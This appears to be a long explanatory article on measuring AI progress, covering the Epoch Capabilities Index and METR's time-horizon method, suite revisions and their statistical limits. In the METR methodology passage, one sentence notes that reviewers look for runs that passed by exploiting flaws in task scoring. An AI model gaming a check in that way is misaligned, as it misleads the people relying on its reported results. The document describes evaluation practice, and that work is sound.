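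No simple formula converts an old total into a new one. If version 5 had only lowered every score by a fixed amount, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model would still be 3 points. If it had stretched the scale uniformly, the difference between the lowest and highest effort settings would have grown by the same factor for every model. Instead, it grew by a factor of 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 20 points to 29, and doubled for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 10 to 20.

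Changing the tests usually affects the distances between models more than their order. When Zhu removed benchmarks flagged for contamination from the quality estimates behind the price index, the ranking of models stayed almost identical, with an agreement of 0.998. But the estimated yearly change in prices shifted by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. A stable ranking therefore doesn't prove that the estimated pace of progress is stable. Models that are close together can also change places, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did when it dropped from fourth to seventh or lower, although some of the models now above it may be newer.

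Recovering the distances requires running the same models on both the old and the new test. In the example with two tests, only the model from year 4 is suitable, because it scores 98% on the old test and 12% on the new one, while every other model scores very close to 0% or 100% on at least one of them. Raschka's gallery keeps the version 4.3.2 scores next to the new ones, but only 15 of its 110 models have version 5 totals, so at most 15 can link the two versions.

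## Can many benchmarks be joined into one long-running scale?

Researchers can put results from many benchmarks on one scale if enough models have scores on more than one benchmark. Such a scale ranks models released years apart reasonably well and gives a rough estimate of the pace of progress. One unit may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, because its size depends partly on an assumption about how scores rise with capability.

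The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

### Working backwards from the scores

The method gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two numbers, its difficulty D and its slope α. Together they predict the score:

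score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the S-shaped curve from the earlier two-test example, on which a model scores 50% when C equals D. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the idea to chess ratings, where puzzles can be rated on the same scale as players.

Only the scores are known at the start. The researchers collected 1,324 of them, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run a few of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, and took the other results from outside sources. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. If a model had several scores on one benchmark from different test set-ups, they used the highest.

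A computer then fits C, D and α to the scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

The scores alone can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so all the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is multiplied by 10 and every slope is divided by 10. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Choosing a different benchmark made little difference to the results.

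Fixing those two values leaves 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores. The method does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that newer or larger models are better.

### Comparing two models that share no test

Suppose an old model has a score only on an old test, and a new model has a score only on a new one. A third model, released between them, has scores on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

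| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | – | 0.5 |
| Linking model | 82% | 18% | 1.5 |
| New model | – | 62% | 3.5 |

On the logistic curve, 62% corresponds to half a unit above a test's difficulty, so the old model's capability is 0.5. The linking model's 82% puts it at 1.5. Its 18% on the new test means it is 1.5 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model is half a unit above that, at 3.5, which is 3 units ahead of the old model. The formula also fills in the empty cells, predicting that the old model would score about 8% on the new test and the new model about 97% on the old one.

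This comparison depends on the linking model's score of 18% on the new test. If that test has only 50 questions, the standard error of the score is about 5 points. A score of 13% would increase the gap between the old and new models to 3.4 units, and 23% would reduce it to 2.7. Every other model that had taken only the new test would move up or down by the same amount.

The slope matters even more. If the new test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at about 2.3 and the new model at 2.5, so the gap would be 2 units instead of 3. Determining the slope takes a second linking model, because the old test would then give the distance between the two linking models, and their scores on the new test would show how much the score changes over that distance. Real fits use many linking models at once, so that errors in individual scores partly cancel.

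### Half a unit a year

On the scale anchored to WinoGrande, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

This estimate comes from models released since 2023. When the researchers included the much sparser results from earlier years, the pace fell to 0.42 units a year. They also repeated the main fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a few particular tests. But random removal leaves the mix of subjects roughly the same, so this check is little help in predicting how the estimate would change if, for example, coding tests became a larger part of the collection.

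The researchers also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to popular tests. They estimated capabilities twice, once using benchmarks that large AI developers had reported and once using benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, less than three months of progress at the average pace. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine or ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

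To make the units more concrete, the researchers compared them with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), while GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

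By the fitted formula, a gain of 0.55 units of capability multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the time horizon doubles about every four months. The close fit is some evidence that the joined scale captures more than a typical single benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the joined scale and the time horizon measure the same thing, since almost any two measures that rise with each generation of models will be correlated.

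The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are the least certain numbers on the scale. On a very hard test, most models score close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. If the best model scores 2%, the test's difficulty is 3.9 units above that model with a slope of 1, but only 1 unit above it with a slope of 4. At 0.55 units a year, models would reach 50% in about seven years with the first slope and in under two with the second. The researchers think their method overestimates these difficulties. The scale is therefore better at describing past progress than at predicting how long a new benchmark will last.

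### The index as Epoch AI publishes it

The ECI uses the same formula with more familiar-looking numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those two. One unit on the WinoGrande scale equals roughly 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which has replaced least squares in the published version. It produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. The ECI is the average of that range, and Epoch AI also gives an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The fit estimates how noisy each benchmark is and allows for less noise in scores near 0% and 100%.

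Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI should saturate sooner.

The table shows some of the models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI downloaded the data on 1 September 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

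| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The record rose by 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, in a little over three years. That is about 11 points a year, and the pace has been faster since 2024. Epoch AI extended the recent trend of 14 points a year and projected that a record-setting model released in mid-November 2026 would score about 168, with a range of 164 to 174.

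Differences of one or two points between the leading models mean little. The interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either way, which is nearly three months of progress at the recent pace. The fixed values also make GPT-5's score look more certain than it is, because the uncertainty in its results is included in the other models' intervals instead.

Published values also change after a model's release. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave an ECI of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By September, Opus 5 had 161.6 and Fable 5 had 162.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol was behind both with 161.1. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can slightly shift the value of a model whose own scores have not changed. A trend plot should therefore take all its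 values from the same edition of the index.

These revisions are small compared with the changes in the Artificial Analysis index. In September, two new versions of that index within about a week turned Claude Fable 5.1's 66–61 lead over GPT-6 Astra into a tie at 53, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. The ECI avoids most of this drop because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Adding a hard test lowers a model's average score, but it lowers the model's ECI only if the model does worse on the test than its other results predict.

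### One number for many skills

A single capability value implies that a better model is better at everything, which is not quite true. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, a geography test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The larger one is close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

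The single number still predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained an average of 71% of the variation, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. That makes it a reasonable summary of language models trained in similar ways for similar uses. It works less well for specialised models, which Epoch AI warns can have a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

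A single scale fails more clearly when people are added to it. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering of difficulty fits both groups. Even among language models, the number of separate abilities researchers find depends on which models they study. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three abilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to the changing population of models. A general scale that fitted the models of 2023 may therefore fit those of 2026 less well.

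### Whole benchmarks and missing scores

The method is based on item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that normally works with right and wrong answers to individual questions. The ECI uses only the total score on each benchmark, so in effect it treats a whole benchmark as one question. The fit therefore depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty and published a score for each, the same questions would count about twice as much.

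The researchers used totals because answers to individual questions are not available for many benchmarks, and they wanted as wide a range of subjects and difficulties as possible. The current version estimates the noise of each benchmark, which gives erratic tests less influence. This does not solve the problem of splitting, because both halves of a good benchmark would look reliable.

Missing results are a larger difficulty. The paper's data contain only 19% of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model on average. Models from different periods often have no test in common, so the distance between them depends on a chain of linking models, as in the worked example. The estimates are very imprecise where few models or tests lie near a given level. For example, StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from April 2023, has an ECI of 54, with an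 interval from 33 to 72.

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that leaving out models from before 2023 made it hard to judge how well the method would work once current benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021, but its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the early estimates are highly uncertain.

The ECI will also keep needing new benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a future model that scored above 90% on all but three tests would get no ECI value. Joining benchmarks makes old results usable for longer, but it can't measure models beyond the range of every test in the collection.

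### What determines the size of a unit?

Measuring the speed of progress requires an interval scale, not just a correct ranking. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, so we can say that AI improved twice as much this year as last year. Epoch AI describes the ECI as such a scale, saying that in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

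Lewis's argument about the ECI starts from the curve that converts scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts increases from 50% to 73% and from 95% to 98% as one unit each. On a straight line, the first increase would be about eight times as large as the second. The scores alone don't establish which conversion is right. The ECI method's developers tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

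This matters less than it first seems, because most models have scores on tests of different difficulty. A model near the top of one test's curve is often near the middle of another's, where a straight line and the logistic curve are almost the same. Lewis accepts that swapping one standard curve for another would mostly change the fine detail.

The more serious objection is that benchmarks may not all follow the same curve, shifted and stretched. In the worked example, the linking model scored 18% on the new test, which the formula converted to a difficulty 1.5 units above that of a test on which the model would score 50%. But if 18% of the new test's questions are easy enough for every recent model to solve and the rest are all much harder, the score shows only that the hard questions are beyond the linking model. They could be 2 units beyond it or 6, and the distance between the old and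 new models would change accordingly, although every score in the table would stay the same.

If each benchmark's curve can take any rising shape, the data determine only the order of the models. A scale with large steps at the top and small ones at the bottom would then fit exactly as well as an even one. Lewis compares the ECI's units to IQ points in this respect. Test designers choose a conversion that gives IQ scores a bell-shaped distribution, so the difference between 85 and 100 equals that between 130 and 145 by definition.

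The common curve is wrong for benchmarks with faulty answer keys, for example, because the ECI formula assumes that scores can approach 100%. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and the benchmark's slope is 1, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%, and the formula places it 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Any more capable model gets the same score, so the benchmark pulls the estimates for the best models together.

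Researchers can partly check the assumption of a common curve when many models have taken the same two neighbouring tests, by seeing whether the formula predicts scores on the second from scores on the first over the whole range. The fairly high R² values suggest that the assumption is not badly wrong on average. But the checks are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which have fewer results and largely determine how far ahead the latest models appear to be.

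Within the model, each additional point on the ECI multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. A year's progress, at 14 points, multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML, so a year of progress has no single size even when measured by odds. Lewis points out that a set of benchmarks with identical slopes would remove this difference and yield a true interval scale. Its units would still describe success on benchmark questions, and nobody knows how that relates to general ability in mathematics or programming.

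Some claims depend more than others on the assumed curve. The claim that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-4 does not depend on it at all. The estimate of 0.55 units a year is meaningful as an average over several generations of models and tests, in which local distortions can partly cancel. Comparing two particular jumps is riskier. In the fit that includes models from before 2023, capability rose by 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers mention the sparse early data as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the two jumps were measured on largely different tests, so their relative size depends heavily on the assumption that those tests follow the same curve.

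An earlier forum essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, suggests avoiding the question of units where possible. It recommends showing how much models have improved by putting sample outputs side by side or tracking specific milestones. This gives up the long trend line but requires no assumption about the shape of a curve.

### Four abilities, or thousands of questions

Two studies from 2026 try to relax the assumptions behind the ECI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes every model by four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and their weighted sum replaces the single capability in the formula. The researchers also included nine levels of human skill, from average people to committees of experts, and set a minimum score on each benchmark to account for guessing. They named the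 four abilities after the tests that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. Part of this advantage may come from the human results, which one scale fits badly. A single number would not show that the best models were above all nine human levels on scientific knowledge but had probably passed only the lower ones on fluid intelligence.

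The extra detail requires far more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, partly because the researchers counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the previous one. The second assumption, which the ECI does not make, is a drawback for measuring progress because it builds some of the expected improvement into the result.

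Even then, the ten runs produced two different answers. The best models had passed average people on fluid intelligence in six runs but not in the other four. Current models' values for the legacy ability also come mainly from the assumptions, because the benchmarks that define that ability most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six theories of how abilities relate to one another, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. For each theory, the researchers repeatedly drew a sample of questions, fitted a statistical model, and tested its predictions on answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the statistical model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than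 to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A statistical model with one general ability reached 0.90. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95, the highest score. Treating the benchmarks as unrelated also reached 0.95 but explained the correlations between them less well. Letting the benchmark-specific abilities correlate lowered the score to between 0.73 and 0.77 on the held-back answers. A general scale is therefore a good approximation, and adding an ability specific to each benchmark improves it, but more flexibility than that can make predictions worse.

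The same study supports using a general scale instead of raw scores. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently performance rises with model size across different benchmarks, contributors and types of model. On a scale where 1 means the relationship is the same everywhere, raw scores reached 0.53 and general ability reached 0.97. This result is about model size, not release date, but separating general ability from the peculiarities of each test should help with trends over time for the same reason.

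Under each of the six theories, the same models still tended to answer certain questions correctly for reasons unrelated to the abilities in the theory. Many leaderboard entries were also modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries contain less information than 4,000 independent models would.

The main limitation of the question-level approach for a long-running trend is that it needs individual answers from both old and new models, and a leaderboard of open models does not cover the closed models that have set most of the records. The ECI can include those models because it accepts published total scores. Running older benchmarks on current models, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab suggests, would fill some of the gaps for either approach and would cost much less than writing new tests.

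## Can the length of tasks AI completes replace benchmark percentages?

The nonprofit METR measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. A length in hours is easy to understand and has no maximum score like 100%. But METR estimates this length from a model's passes and failures on a fixed set of tasks, so the measure saturates too. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks.

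### From passes and failures to hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model should complete half the time. The time experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and AI agents often seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. The time horizon does not describe how long the model itself works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

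Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable human times, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

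A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Each model attempts every task about six to eight times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

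P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h / t)^β. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on human working times, so the time horizon has an external unit, which the ECI lacks.

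How quickly success falls as tasks get longer matters as much as the time horizon itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. On the logistic curve through those two points, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles, so the model would still complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks and a quarter of 30-hour tasks.

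A 50% horizon is also a weak predictor of success on any one task. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of the outcomes evidently depend on some property other than length.

### Why hours have a ceiling too

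Suppose a suite's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, roughly the range of METR's, and are spread evenly across the 16.7 doublings of length in that range. A model solves most tasks shorter than its horizon and fails most longer ones. Except near the ends of the range, the shorter tasks it fails roughly offset the longer ones it solves, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to its score. A score of 70% corresponds to a horizon of about 55 minutes, and 76% to a little under two hours.

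In this example, the logarithm of the horizon is the percentage score on another scale. METR's real suite behaves similarly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the general ability of 26 AI models from their results on the suite, without converting ability into minutes. Once shifted and stretched to fit, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). In the simplest statistical models of this kind, the total score alone determines the ability estimate when all AI models attempt the same tasks equally often.

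The estimate of a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, becomes unreliable well before the model solves every task, because locating that point requires tasks it usually fails. If it solves them all, the results show only that its horizon is longer than the longest task, and 40 hours fits them as well as 4,000. Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100%, the estimate in hours can keep rising, but it increasingly depends on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to the results.

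Using the 80% success horizon delays saturation because a model reaches 80% on shorter tasks first. But the 80% horizon depends more than the 50% horizon on the shape of the fitted curve and on occasional failures at easy tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### The same models on two versions of the suite

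METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1 early in 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. It also moved the tests to different software, which had a fairly small effect. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, some of which appear below.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with human times | 6 | 5 |
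| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's under version 1.0 and 59 times as long under version 1.1, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. The estimate for the whole period from 2019 stayed at about seven months, but METR had not rerun the oldest models and used their version 1.0 values in both calculations.

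METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. A trend measured in hours can therefore still change when the tests change.

The longer tasks made estimates at the top of the scale more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, so most of the added range depended on researchers' estimates of how long people would take.

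### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two months after OpenAI released the previous leader, GPT-5.2. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. That range equals about 16 months of progress at the version 1.1 rate, so the estimate could not show whether progress had sped up.

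The 12-hour figure already reflects METR's 3 March correction, which removed a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The table applies those findings to Opus 4.6, using METR's general estimates for recent models where it gives no figure for Opus 4.6 itself.

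| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | down to about 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All task lengths capped at eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

The second row shows how indirect the estimate is. Counting all the short tasks as solved can only improve the model's record, yet it shortens the estimated horizon by three hours. The model actually failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only with a gentle slope. A gentler curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon.

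The private-only result depends on very few tasks. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of those five, and on one of them the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and takes the 40% drop as evidence that a handful of tasks can strongly affect the result.

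Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added further random errors to the lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gives the 30% reduction in the last row of the table, with a very wide uncertainty range.

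More attempts at the same tasks would not narrow the interval much. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% were. Most of the information comes from having different tasks, and the suite had few long ones.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview and the notice about readings above 16 hours on 8 May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the model as reaching the upper edge of METR's range, at roughly 16 hours. The suite's longest tasks took less than 30 hours, so none was twice that long.

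Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. From this and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a rough calculation gives a slope of 1, at which the model would complete about a third of 30-hour tasks. METR would need 144-hour tasks, each more than three working weeks long, before the model failed nine times out of ten. Timing people on such tasks is very expensive.

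Mythos Preview was the last model on the version 1.1 chart. On its page, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without an estimate, and gave limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps. Some forecasters estimated the missing values from capability indexes. According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The suite behind the conversion had no tasks that long, so the data could not show whether the conversion still held at that length.

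### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update on abilities relevant to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. They fit a separate index called MCI alongside time horizons.

The new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

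Researchers can extend the scale by estimating task lengths instead of timing people for weeks, but estimates weaken the scale's link to human time. If the errors are as large as those METR found in version 1.1, an estimate of 100 hours would mean a true length between 25 and 400 hours in 80% of cases. Random errors partly cancel over many tasks, but a shared error does not, and people could easily misjudge long projects in the same direction. If researchers underestimated only the longest tasks, the best models' horizons would come out too short and the trend would appear to flatten.

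Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

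One explanation for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and receives a reward for success, which works best when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. A program usually can't check a choice of research direction, since nobody may know for months whether it was good. METR's earlier suites contained only tasks that a program could score, so their horizons measured progress where this kind of training works best.

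### Does each doubling mean the same?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve that could never decrease, and used the same curve for all 26 models. A second version also gave every task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

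For the models tested, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where on average it barely rose. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the flexible curve was not just following chance patterns, the researchers divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both of their methods scored better on average than METR's type of formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4. Some of the new horizon estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models the methods nearly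 agreed, so the flat region doesn't explain the long horizons of 2026.

The finding affects the chart's labels more than its overall shape. METR's horizons match the ability estimates from Nguyen and Fithian's second method more closely than that method's own time horizons do. A reader who treats the chart as an ability scale can therefore largely ignore the flat region, but the minutes it shows for models of the GPT-4 period are unreliable. The researchers don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than a day could include other flat or steep stretches, which METR's formula would not reveal because it assumes a straight line.

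Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with several treatments of these errors, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when all the times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

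METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, although those who gave up might have needed much longer. Including the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Most of the adjustments to Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate, but this one raises the estimates, so METR's figures are not necessarily too high overall.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This would understate the best models' horizons and make progress look slower than it was.

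### The same hours in other kinds of work

A model's time horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to an online collection of mathematical programming problems. It also fitted a different curve, on which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time people need to solve a problem. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. The paper still warns against treating either set of horizons as a fixed property of a model, because the results depend on the people who supplied the times, the type of task and the attempts available for each model.

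Human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty for some kinds of work. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study led by Matthias Mertens that found the same across a wide range of workplace tasks. A horizon in hours would be misleading for such work, even if another measure of difficulty worked well.

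OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison with ordinary work, based on the company's records of its own research. It estimates that agents' success on tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Placing each group at the geometric mean of its range and drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This conversion is rough, but it suggests fast growth from a much lower level than Mythos Preview's 16 hours.

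Part of the difference comes from what the people doing the tasks already know. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. A researcher who knows the code may finish the same work far sooner, so the task counts as shorter in OpenAI's records. Naam cites an estimate that this could account for a factor of up to ten, more than the roughly sevenfold difference between two hours and 16 hours. OpenAI's tasks are also messier than METR's, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

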